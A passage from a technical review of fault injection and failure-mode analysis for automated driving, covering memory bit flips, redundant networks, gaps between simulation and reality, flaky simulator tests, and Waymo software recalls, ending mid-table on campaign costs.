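Reloading the weights works only if the memory itself is not defective. Beigi and colleagues classify 28% to 39% of the faults as probably transient. The others were intermittent or possibly permanent, so the error could return as soon as the software wrote the weights back to the same place. According to *Cerberus* (2026), lasting faults make up a growing share of the total as memory cells shrink. The worksheet row for a damaged weight should therefore state whether the countermeasure also moves the weights to a different part of the memory.

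Protection can also focus on the harmful bits. Ko and colleagues propose a code that records only the range each weight falls in. If a flip moves a weight out of its range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the original range. It leaves small changes within the range uncorrected. Schmedding and colleagues tested a related method, Ranger, which limits the values passed between layers. Ranger cut the accident rate of Learning by Cheating from 100% to 0% for two faults in earlier layers. The rate stayed at 100% for a fault in one of the last layers, because a clipped value there goes almost directly to the steering.

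### Several networks in parallel

A car can also run several perception networks so that the undamaged ones can outvote a damaged one. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this in CARLA with up to three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5. The researchers damaged a detector by overwriting weights in a random layer with values between −100 and 300. These values are very large for weights in a trained network, so the damage resembles a flipped exponent bit more than an average bit flip.

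The car followed another vehicle along one lane. When two or three detectors were running, the car accepted an object only if two of them reported the same class in nearly the same place.

| Detectors running | Damaged | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
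| 3 | 2 | 5 to 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 of 10 |

Where there are two numbers, Wen and colleagues tested two combinations of detectors. The important row is the one for three detectors with one damaged. None of the 20 runs across its two combinations ended in a collision, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14% on this one short route.

Two detectors were not enough because the voter produced no output when they disagreed, so the car kept its speed and ran into the vehicle ahead. In a follow-up paper, *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), the same group calculated that two networks are more reliable than three, at 96.7% against 95.3% when the system also reloads the networks regularly. The calculation counts a skipped output as safe. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking does not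 hold where skipping is dangerous, and it was dangerous in their own driving runs.

The follow-up also assumes that a network becomes damaged every 25 minutes on average, partly to allow for attacks. Accidental memory faults are far rarer, so the paper's estimate of the benefit of reloading every five minutes does not apply to them.

Voting helps much less with ordinary mistakes, because networks tend to make the same ones. Wen and colleagues trained three networks to recognize traffic signs, and on average each misread 6.3% of the test images. If the mistakes were independent, at least two networks would be wrong together on only 1.1% of images. In fact, any two networks shared about 37% of their mistakes. With *p* for the error rate and α for the overlap, the chance that at least two are wrong is

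3αp(1 − α) + α²p = 5.3%,

which is hardly better than one network alone. The follow-up lists 1.1% for three healthy networks in spite of the overlap, because the formula it applies there multiplies the first term by *p* a second time.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) defines the limits of voting for object detectors. Suppose two detectors process a scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Depending on the voting rule, the system gets one or two of the three objects right, but no rule can recover the dog. A rule that accepts every detection would find the bicycle, but it would also accept every false box from a damaged detector, and one of the damaged detectors in the CARLA tests drew many of them.

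Parallel networks protect better against a damaged weight, which affects one network, than against an object missing from all their training images, such as an overturned trailer. The networks can also fail together if they share a memory chip, and the CARLA experiments assume that the voter never fails. Wen and colleagues did not measure the overhead of the extra computing. The check bits that Buch recommends take up about 6% more memory, so for accidental memory faults alone, better error correction probably adds less overhead.

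## How closely simulated effects match hardware, other simulators and real vehicles

Nearly all the effects in the driving studies occurred in a simulator. They include the van that kept driving until it hit something after its lidar stopped sending data, and the crashes that followed two flipped bits. An engineer who copies such an effect into an FMEA table assumes that a real car would react the same way. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by repeating tests in the same simulator, in a different simulator, on the kind of computer used in cars, or on a physical vehicle.

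### Five sources of mismatch

A simulated effect can differ from the real one because of the simulated sensor data, the simulated vehicle's motion, the behaviour of other road users, the speed of the computer, or the fault model. Even a small difference can change the worksheet entry. At 20 m/s, with three missed frames, the invented car stopped 0.7 m before the obstacle, so its entry would be "no collision". Each line below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

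| Source of mismatch | What is different in reality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The obstacle blends into the road, and the network needs one more frame to detect it | The car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |
| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes manage 5 m/s² instead of 6 | The car hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s |
| Other road users | A driver following 20 m behind takes 1.2 s to react instead of 0.8 s | The car behind hits the car at 6.9 m/s |
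| Computer timing | The computer reacts 50 ms later | The car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s |
| Fault model | The fault hides the obstacle for six frames instead of three | The car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s |

A mismatch between the simulator and the real vehicle can change the verdict on a fault without changing the size of the fault's effect. With the weaker brakes, the car needs the full 40 m to stop, so it has no room to spare even without a fault. Three missed frames use up 6 m of road with either set of brakes. An FMEA row that records the lost distance as well as the verdict is easier to correct once somebody has measured the real brakes.

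*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes two kinds of wrong verdict. False confidence occurs when the simulator is more benign than reality, so the car passes in simulation but fails on the road. False alarms occur when the simulator is harsher, and engineers then look for defects that exist only in the simulator, like the bug that stopped one of the e-bike simulations with an error. In an FMEA, false confidence is more dangerous because a row marked "no effect" usually gets no countermeasure.

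The reviewed studies concentrate on some of the five sources, with 84 addressing only perception, 21 only vehicle actuation and 15 only the behaviour of other road users. Among the studies that try to narrow the gap, only two model the timing of the computing hardware, and the list of research targets has no category for injected faults. An FMEA needs safety outcomes such as collision rates, but only 34 studies report them, while 107 report sensor or perception results.

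### The same pedestrian in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that detects pedestrians ahead of a car and warns the driver. To make the two simulations as similar as possible, they used a straight road with one crossing pedestrian and no buildings or shadows. Moving the tests to Pro-SiVIC still took considerable work during a two-month research visit.

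In each simulator, a search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed until it had 400 scenarios with a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran every scenario in the other simulator.

| Scenarios from | Verdict there | Number | Same verdict in the other simulator | Opposite verdict |
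|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Unsafe | 229 | 78 | 151 |
| PreScan | Safe | 171 | 133 | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | Unsafe | 236 | 212 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC | Safe | 164 | 164 | 0 |

The verdict was reversed for 47% of the PreScan scenarios when they were run in Pro-SiVIC, but for only 6% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios when they were run in PreScan. It is unclear why the rates differ so much, but a single "agreement rate" for a pair of simulators would be misleading.

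PeVi never brakes, so it cannot change how close the car comes to the pedestrian, which makes it possible to separate two of the sources of mismatch. In the other simulator, 125 of the PreScan scenarios and 124 of the Pro-SiVIC ones were no longer dangerous. Those changes must come from how the simulators move the car and the pedestrian, or from small errors in copying the starting positions. Among the scenarios that stayed dangerous, PeVi's detection changed in 83 of the 275 from PreScan and in none of the 276 from Pro-SiVIC. The simulated sensors and the pedestrian's appearance are likely causes of the changes in detection. PreScan's default pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who ran like a sprinter.

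The simulators did agree on one broad finding, that PeVi failed in every scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Either simulator would have led to the same FMEA row for "misses pedestrians at high speed", but a row about a particular walking direction would have depended on which simulator was used.

Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator, and later tools automate this. The framework in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) favours test cases that give the same result in different simulators, on the assumption that these are more reliable. *SimFusion* (2026) describes tests of two driving systems, Autoware and FrenetiX, in four simulators with different levels of detail.

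Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because simulators can share the same errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with a physical test. This applies especially to injected faults. If engineers copy the same formula for raindrops on a lens into two simulators, comparing them can reveal errors in the roads, the physics and the rendering, but not in the raindrop formula.

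### Runs that do not repeat

The same test can also give different results when run twice in the same simulator. Software testers call such a test flaky. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA may be flaky. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they attribute this to unintended randomness in the simulator, for example from bugs and the rendering engine. Secci and Ceccarelli, Matos and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues used CARLA for their fault injections.

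*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) gives a lower estimate of the share of flaky tests, 1% to 5% depending on what counts as a failure. The researchers discarded these tests, which makes sense for a training dataset, but an FMEA team that did the same would lose the scenarios in which the car is closest to failing.

The randomness has several origins:

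- The driving software can cause it. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Baidu's Apollo in the SVL simulator did not fully recur with identical inputs, largely because Apollo itself does not always compute the same result.
- The computers that run the test can cause it. The same study found that the simulations became slower and less responsive after many tests. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes variation of this kind for a small wheeled robot.
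- Drones show it too. *SensoDat* (2024) mentions drone tests that differed between simulation runs, as well as between simulation and reality.

If the driving software behaves randomly, the real car will too, so the FMEA should include the resulting spread of effects. Randomness from the rendering engine or an overloaded test computer does not occur in the real car, so engineers should remove it or average it out.

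Flakiness is a particular problem for fault injection, which relies on comparing an injected run with a golden run. Suppose a healthy car collides by chance in 10% of the runs of a scenario, and an injected fault has no effect. In 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases, the golden run will be safe and the injected run will end in a collision. A campaign that tried 1,000 harmless faults once each would list about 90 of them as dangerous. To distinguish a true collision rate of 30% from the background rate of 10%, engineers need about 60 runs with the fault and 60 without it.

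*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studies how flaky simulations affect automated test searches, and whether machine learning can identify flaky tests with fewer reruns. Borg and colleagues instead ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

### Faults on real computing hardware

Borg and colleagues needed the repetitions because of a timing problem. Pro-SiVIC sent PeVi a message every 40 ms, but the program that ran PeVi was too slow to receive them all, and about one in five was lost. The test equipment had in effect injected an unplanned fault. Borg and colleagues concluded that this did not affect their results, since neighbouring messages contained nearly the same information.

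A simulation that uses only software can also err in the opposite direction, because simulated time can wait until the driving program has finished calculating, which hides delays that would occur in a car. Worksheet analysis also treats time coarsely. Munaro and Muntean (2022), in *Early Assessment of System-Level Safety Mechanisms through Co-Simulation-based Fault Injection*, therefore simulate which processor runs each program and how messages travel between them. Injecting faults into this simulation can reveal timing problems such as instability, where a late correction makes the car's error grow instead of shrink.

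Delays also show up in hardware-in-the-loop tests. In *ADDT*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) connected a workstation running CARLA to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The Jetson receives images from three or six simulated cameras ten times a second and returns driving commands 100 times a second. If it computes too slowly, the simulated car reacts late. They compared latency with data from nuScenes but did not inject faults into a physical car.

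*FaultGene* (October 2026) builds on this platform and uses a language model to write the fault tests. An engineer supplies a working scenario and describes the fault, its severity and its starting condition. The model returns a new scenario program meant to reproduce the fault's effect. To train the model, the researchers had it draft tests for 600 combinations of scenario and fault, compared the runs with reference tests engineers had prepared by hand, and corrected the drafts. They then evaluated it on 200 new combinations.

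One experiment dropped a share of the camera frames while a car followed another vehicle, took a sharp turn or overtook. The car's driving software had separate perception, planning and control programs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the manoeuvre succeeded.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped: reference | 1%: generated | 10% dropped: reference | 10%: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
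| Vehicle following | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% | 92.37% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.58% | 88.75% | 86.18% |
| Overtaking | 97.08% | 94.83% | 54.58% | 62.33% |

In both the reference and the generated tests, overtaking had the lowest success rate at every drop rate, and vehicle following had the highest at a 10% drop rate. But raising the drop rate from 1% to 10% reduced overtaking success by 42.5 points in the reference tests and by 32.5 points in the generated ones, so the generated tests understated the effect by about a quarter. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The reference percentages are consistent with counts out of 240 runs (131 of 240 is 54.58%). If the generated percentages come from a similar number of runs, the 7.75-point gap at a 10% drop rate is not quite large enough to rule out chance.

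An engineer could use the generated tests to decide that overtaking deserves the most attention, but should be careful about using them to estimate severity or failure rates. The researchers corrected the training examples until they resembled the reference tests, so some agreement was to be expected. Both sets of tests ran in CARLA, so they don't measure how often a real car that loses 10% of its frames would fail to overtake.

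The model mainly saves preparation time. *FaultGene* estimates that preparing the tests for one type of fault takes 12 hours by hand and 10 minutes with the model. For 20 fault types, that reduces preparation from 240 hours to 3.3. Each test still takes 12 minutes to run, including set-up, so a campaign of 1,000 runs takes 203 hours in total instead of 440.

The estimate leaves out the time spent preparing a reference by hand for each training example. If each reference took only an hour, the 600 examples would use up the time saved in two and a half such campaigns. The generated tests also need checking. For the system with separate programs, 96% compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about one test in nine failed to compile or finish. The researchers also list as a limitation that the training did not use timing measurements from the hardware. Timing is one of the main reasons to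 test on hardware.

### The same corruption on a real car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a simulated car with a physical one. The physical car, a 1:16 scale Donkey Car that drives at up to 5 km/h, ran on an indoor track 11 m long. They rebuilt the track in a simulator from a photograph and matched the simulated camera to the real one. They then trained three networks to steer from camera images, both in the simulator and on the physical track.

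Software corrupted the cars' camera images as they drove, in 19 ways such as blur, fog and changed brightness, each at five strengths. Stocco and colleagues tested three networks this way, running each of the 285 combinations for one lap in the simulator and one on the real track. They scored each lap from 0, if the car stayed on the track, to 15, if it left in the first section and never returned.

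The real and simulated cars scored the same in 58% of the combinations. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. For an FMEA, it matters more whether faults that looked harmless in simulation were also harmless on the real car. Of 86 combinations in which the simulated car stayed on the track, 25 (29%) made the real car leave it, and in 21 of those it did not get back. The reverse was less common. By the study's counts, the real car completed the lap without error in only about 9% of the combinations that had gone wrong in simulation.

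The type of corruption made a large difference. These are the shares of laps in which the car left the track and did not return, added up over the three networks:

| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Simulated car | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 60 | 83% | 82% |
| Noise | 60 | 65% | 68% |
| Blur | 75 | 48% | 76% |
| Brightness, contrast and colour saturation | 45 | 47% | 80% |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 13% | 18% |

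Here even the ranking changed, with noise more harmful than changed brightness in simulation but less harmful on the real track. An engineer with a budget for only two countermeasures would have addressed weather and noise based on the simulation, but weather and brightness based on the physical test.

Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images contain noise and lighting changes that the simulator lacks, and that the real steering reacts with a delay. In normal driving, the networks' steering angles in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the real car's path was less smooth. Similar network outputs for simulated and real images are therefore not enough to show that the car will drive the same way.

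Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so the differences between the simulated and real cars include differences between the networks. They ran only one lap per combination, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. The real car was a model driving alone on a track, so the results don't cover other road users, and its dynamics differ from those of a car that weighs a tonne and a half. Software applied the same fault model to the images in both settings, so the experiment cannot show whether software blur resembles a misted lens.

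One of their results could help an FMEA team choose which "no effect" rows to check on a physical vehicle. They estimated each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its steering varied. Among the 86 combinations that were harmless in simulation, 42 had uncertainty above the median for the simulated runs. Of those, 21 failed on the real track, compared with 4 of the other 44. Testing only those 42 on the track would have found 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours of physical driving.

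### Why searches exaggerate

Stocco and colleagues also tried images with a faint pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. This time the pattern did more harm in simulation than on the real track in 16 of 36 combinations, and the reverse never happened.

Other searches have also found dangerous cases that did not recur elsewhere. About four in ten of the camera violations that Tian and colleagues found by searching did not recur on their real car. Borg and colleagues found that 66% of the scenarios a search had identified as unsafe in PreScan were safe in Pro-SiVIC. A search keeps the cases that cause the most trouble in one simulator, including those that depend on that simulator's quirks, so some will not recur elsewhere.

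A high severity found by a search is more likely to be a false alarm, and repeating a few such cases in another simulator or on a test track can show which ones persist. A "no effect" entry from an ordinary fault is more likely to give false confidence, as it did for 29% of the corruptions on the model car. To find these errors, engineers would have to repeat some of the cases that seemed harmless, which they are less likely to do.

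### Mixing real and simulated parts

Engineers can narrow down the source of a mismatch by replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four set-ups, from software alone to real driving. The driving system often failed in software-only simulation where it succeeded in real driving, and vice versa. Using a real vehicle in simulated surroundings reduced the errors in how the car moved, but the perception errors remained. Mixed reality, in which a real car with real perception drives among simulated obstacles, matched real driving most closely.

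The best set-up for fault injection therefore depends on the fault. Testing a weak brake requires a real vehicle, but the surroundings can be simulated. A flipped bit has to be tested on the real computer, as on the ADDT platform. A dirty lens requires a real camera, and mixed reality would let engineers put real dirt on the lens without putting a real pedestrian in front of the car. Other drivers are still simulated in all these set-ups, so whether needless braking causes a rear-end collision depends on how the driver behind is assumed to react.

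### The missing comparison

The most useful comparison would cause a physical fault in a full-size car and simulate the same fault in the same car on the same road, including faults that turned out to be harmless. None of these studies did this. Tian and colleagues used a full-size car, but only for imitated faults that had already caused violations in simulation. Stocco and colleagues included the harmless cases, but used a model car and software corruption. The hardware-in-the-loop tests used a real computer but no car. As a result, no one has measured how often a full-size car fails after a fault that looked harmless in simulation.

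Such measurements may exist unpublished. Manufacturers test faults on their own tracks, and the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues left out industrial reports. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, approval authorities also check how the system reacts to a false signal from at least one of its units. A manufacturer could provide some of the missing data with little extra effort by simulating each of these checks beforehand and publishing the simulated and measured results.

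Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full two-by-two table of passes and failures in simulation and reality, with cases near the pass mark listed separately from routine ones. This would take a fairly large number of physical tests, because even if 30 faults that are harmless in simulation were also harmless on the road, the true rate of false confidence could still be about 10%.

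### What regulators ask for

The EU's approval rules for automated driving systems, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, came into force in 2022. They allow manufacturers to use virtual tests but require a credibility assessment of the simulation tools. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the system and driving conditions being tested.

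The vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has issued non-binding guidelines with similar aims. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. The forum had set June 2026 as its target for adopting a binding regulation on automated driving systems.

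Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, combines a check of the simulation model with physical tests. Its virtual testing protocol allows idealised perception, in which the simulation gives the car the exact position of everything around it. Passing this check is good evidence about how the car brakes and steers, but it does not support an FMEA row about a dirty camera, because the simulated car never uses its camera.

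The requirement to justify conclusions beyond the tested scenarios is especially hard to meet for fault injection, because faults can push a simulator outside the conditions in which it was checked. A manufacturer might show that its simulated lidar matches the real one in dry weather and in rain. If its engineers then add severe noise to the lidar data, the perception network receives a kind of input that nobody has compared with real data. Similarly, if a steering fault makes the simulated car skid, the tyre model is unchecked unless someone has measured the real car skidding. A credibility assessment based on normal driving therefore supports the fault-free golden run much better than the injected run.

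It is still unclear how much physical evidence is enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for measurable criteria for each type of claim and argue that a verdict may have to remain unresolved when a plausible mismatch could reverse it. An FMEA could apply this rule by entering the invented car's 0.7 m margin after three missed frames as "unresolved, needs a braking test" instead of "no collision". The 13.75 m margin at 15 m/s with the half-second monitor would not need a braking test.

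If a manufacturer retrains the network, replaces the sensor model or updates the simulator, some earlier comparisons no longer apply, and engineers have to work out which FMEA rows relied on them. The standards body ASAM has a project on how companies exchange information about simulation quality, which could make this easier, but the project had not released a standard as of October 2026.

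## Recalled robotaxis: do road failures resemble injected ones?

Engineers choose which faults to inject, so a simulation campaign can miss a failure nobody thought of. Recalls of driverless cars offer an outside check on the fault list because they involve failures that happened on public roads. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about the defect, the events behind it and the remedy. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its driving software at least eight times between February 2024 and November 2026.

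For each recall, an engineer can ask whether a component broke and whether an injected perception error could cause the same behaviour. If the answer to both is no, every part may have worked as specified even though the car did the wrong thing.

The reports answer these questions only briefly. For the six recalls up to July 2026, Waymo left the cause field on NHTSA's form blank or entered "not reported", so the causes below come from its descriptions of the defects. It did the same with the field for warnings that can occur, which would have helped with the detection score.

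### Wrong predictions about other vehicles

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars hit it at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle that does not follow straight behind the truck. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected cars.

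The cars had presumably detected the pickup, since the report gives only the prediction as the cause. Engineers could have reproduced the collision by corrupting the predicted path, but they would first have had to think of a vehicle that moves this way. They would then not have needed to inject a fault, because a golden run with a pickup towed at an angle would probably have ended in the same collision.

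The two collisions probably had a common cause, because both cars ran the same software and encountered the same unusual scene. An error model that treats mistakes as independent would almost never produce such a pair.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release on August 20 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 cars by November 17. It reports no collisions and says that the sensors worked normally.

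Engineers could reproduce this by making the software wrongly classify the vehicle as blocking the bus. The fault is easy to inject but hard to think of, because it corrupts a judgement deep inside the planner. They would have had a better chance of finding the problem by treating the new release as the injected change. They could then have compared its run of a stopped-bus scenario with a golden run from the old release, without having to guess the cause in advance.

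The stated cause may not explain every case. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, while Waymo lists 12 related citations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

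### A utility pole, chains and gates

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) says that such a collision could occur only if four conditions held at once:

- The pole stood within the road, and the car's map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface.
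- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo updated both the software and the map for 672 cars.

The wrong perception output and missing map entry in this recall are close to the faults on an ordinary fault list. Engineers could have injected the perception fault by lowering the pole's score or deleting the pole from the object list. On a street with a correct map, however, the road edge would presumably have kept the car away from the pole, and the engineers would have entered "no effect" in the worksheet. Openpilot's wrong camera distances similarly looked harmless because the radar was still working. Only one of the 16 combinations of the four conditions leads to the collision, and a campaign that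 tested each condition only on its own would never reach it.

Waymo's recall of May 2025 covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had asked about 7 of them, and Waymo told the agency about the other 9. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either the way the software detected the barrier or the way it responded, so a reader can't tell how many of them a missing-object fault would have reproduced. Injecting that fault in simulation, like injecting any other, also wouldn't supply the occurrence score.

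### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden officer

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph on April 20, 2026. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. As in most of DiffusionDrive's collisions, it responded wrongly to a correct detection, so an injected perception error could not reproduce the failure.

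As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its 3,791 cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. In FMEA terms, this lowers the occurrence score, but a car that still met deep water on such a road would presumably behave as before.

The construction-zone recall may involve errors of both perception and judgement. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the Bay Area cars failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first version, from June, described the software improvements only in general terms. According to the July version, the new software recognizes construction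 zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. All the affected cars had the new software by June 29.

Deleting the cones and signs from the object list would imitate a car that fails to recognize the zone. Imitating a car that sees the cones and drives between them anyway would require a scenario with a second hazard, such as a stalled lorry, that pushes the car towards the closed lane.

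The remedy did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Those three came after Waymo released an update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The company knows of no collisions or injuries from these events. It is still working on a remedy and is keeping its 4,488 cars off freeways until the remedy is ready.

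At least 15 of the 24 entries in the two freeway recalls are from just three days. Random hardware faults would be spread across the fleet and over time, but a closure that the software misreads can affect every car that passes it. A worksheet that gives the occurrence score for one car does not show this clustering. The reports omit how many Waymo cars handled the same closures correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

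The other recall of November 2026 most closely resembles an injected perception error. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. Engineers could have tested this by removing the officer from the object list for a few seconds, as in the experiments with detection gaps, although on the road the gap occurred without a sensor fault. A tracker that remembers where the officer stood would not be enough, because the software also has to remember the instruction.

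### Comparing the recalls with injected errors

None of the eight recalls involves a component that broke.

| Recall | What the cars did | Stated cause | Remedy | Could an injected perception error reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup | Wrong prediction of its movement | Software | No, the error was in the prediction |
| Utility pole, June 2024 | Hit a pole while pulling over | Low damage score and no road edge in the map | Software and map | Yes, if the map entry is missing too |
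| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 16 collisions with barriers | Detection or response | Software | Partly |
| School buses, December 2025 | Drove on while the bus was still stopped | New prediction method led cars to think they were blocking the bus | Software | No, the error was in prediction and planning |
| Flooded road, May 2026 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | None beyond the behaviour itself | Limits on where and when cars drive | No, the car detected the water |
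| Construction zones, June 2026 | 13 entries | Zone not recognized, or other hazards given priority | Software and operating changes | Partly |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 11 incidents | Lanes wrongly recognized and not avoided | No freeway driving for now | Partly |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Collision after the car lost sight of an officer | Officer temporarily hidden | Software | Yes |

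An injected perception error could have fully reproduced two of the eight recalls, partly reproduced three, and reproduced none of the other three. A campaign would have found less than this beforehand, because the engineers would also have needed to choose the right scenario. Most of the driving studies used ordinary traffic and pedestrians, with no pickup towed at an angle, police officer directing traffic or flooded road. In most of these recalls the unusual part was the scenario, and a golden run in that scenario, with no fault injected, might have revealed the problem.

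Most of the recalls concern performance limits rather than malfunctions, which is good evidence that a fault list containing only broken sensors and flipped bits is incomplete.

### What leaves no recall

Broken components may still matter, because software recalls leave out most hardware faults. JLR's *High Voltage (HV) Battery Pack Assembly Thermal Overload* (2026), for example, describes a hardware recall of the Jaguar I-PACE cars that Waymo uses. Recalls also normally deal with defects that many vehicles share. If a single lidar wears out, the operator replaces it and nobody files a report. Even if the eight recalls were a random sample of the cars' failures, broken components could account for up to about 31% of those failures.

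Masked faults are also missing, because they cause nothing a regulator would notice. Injection studies are much better at finding them, because the engineers know the fault was there.

Some faults are too rare to expect in these records. With the fault rates and other assumptions used earlier for a fleet of a million cars, an uncorrectable memory fault in the network's weights would cause a hazard about once in 5,000 years across Waymo's fleet. This assumes that each of its 4,488 cars has 16 memory chips and drives 5,000 hours a year. We would therefore expect no recall for flipped bits, whether or not the simulated crashes are realistic.

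The reports also depend on what somebody noticed and how the company described it. The chronology in the flood report begins on April 20, 2026, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on April 4. That car may have been on a slower road, which the recall does not cover. Recall dates can also mislead, because Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall for chains and gates more than four months after every car had received the new software. All eight recalls come from one company, so another company's software could fail in different ways.

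Recalls could still supply some of the missing physical comparisons for simulated failures. Each has a known scene, a known outcome and a software release that Waymo presumably still has. Its engineers could rebuild the scene with the towed pickup, run the old release in it, and see whether the simulated car hits the pickup. If it doesn't, the simulator has missed a real failure, and the engineers can look for the part of the simulation that made the scene too easy. To find false alarms, they would also have to rebuild encounters that went well on the road.

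## Choosing scenarios and failure combinations, and what the runs cost

Waymo's car hit a utility pole only because four conditions held at once, and most of the other recalls began with an unusual scene. To catch such cases in simulation, engineers need more scenarios and sometimes more than one fault per run. The number of possible runs then grows so fast that they have to skip most of them, and how they choose which ones to do changes what an entry in the FMEA table means.

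### Counting the runs

Suppose a team has a list of 20 fault types, such as a silent lidar or a tilted camera. It tries each one in 10 scenarios, at 5 start times and 3 severities. A run takes 12 minutes including set-up, the figure that *FaultGene* gives. Single faults then need

20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 runs,

which take 600 hours, or 25 days on one machine.

For two faults in the same run, the 20 types form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each fault has 15 possible combinations of start time and severity, so each pair has 15 × 15 = 225. Testing all of these in 10 scenarios takes 190 × 225 × 10 = 427,500 runs. For *k* faults at once, the number of runs is C(20, *k*) × 15^*k* × 10, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* types out of 20.

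| Faults per run | Combinations of types | Runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
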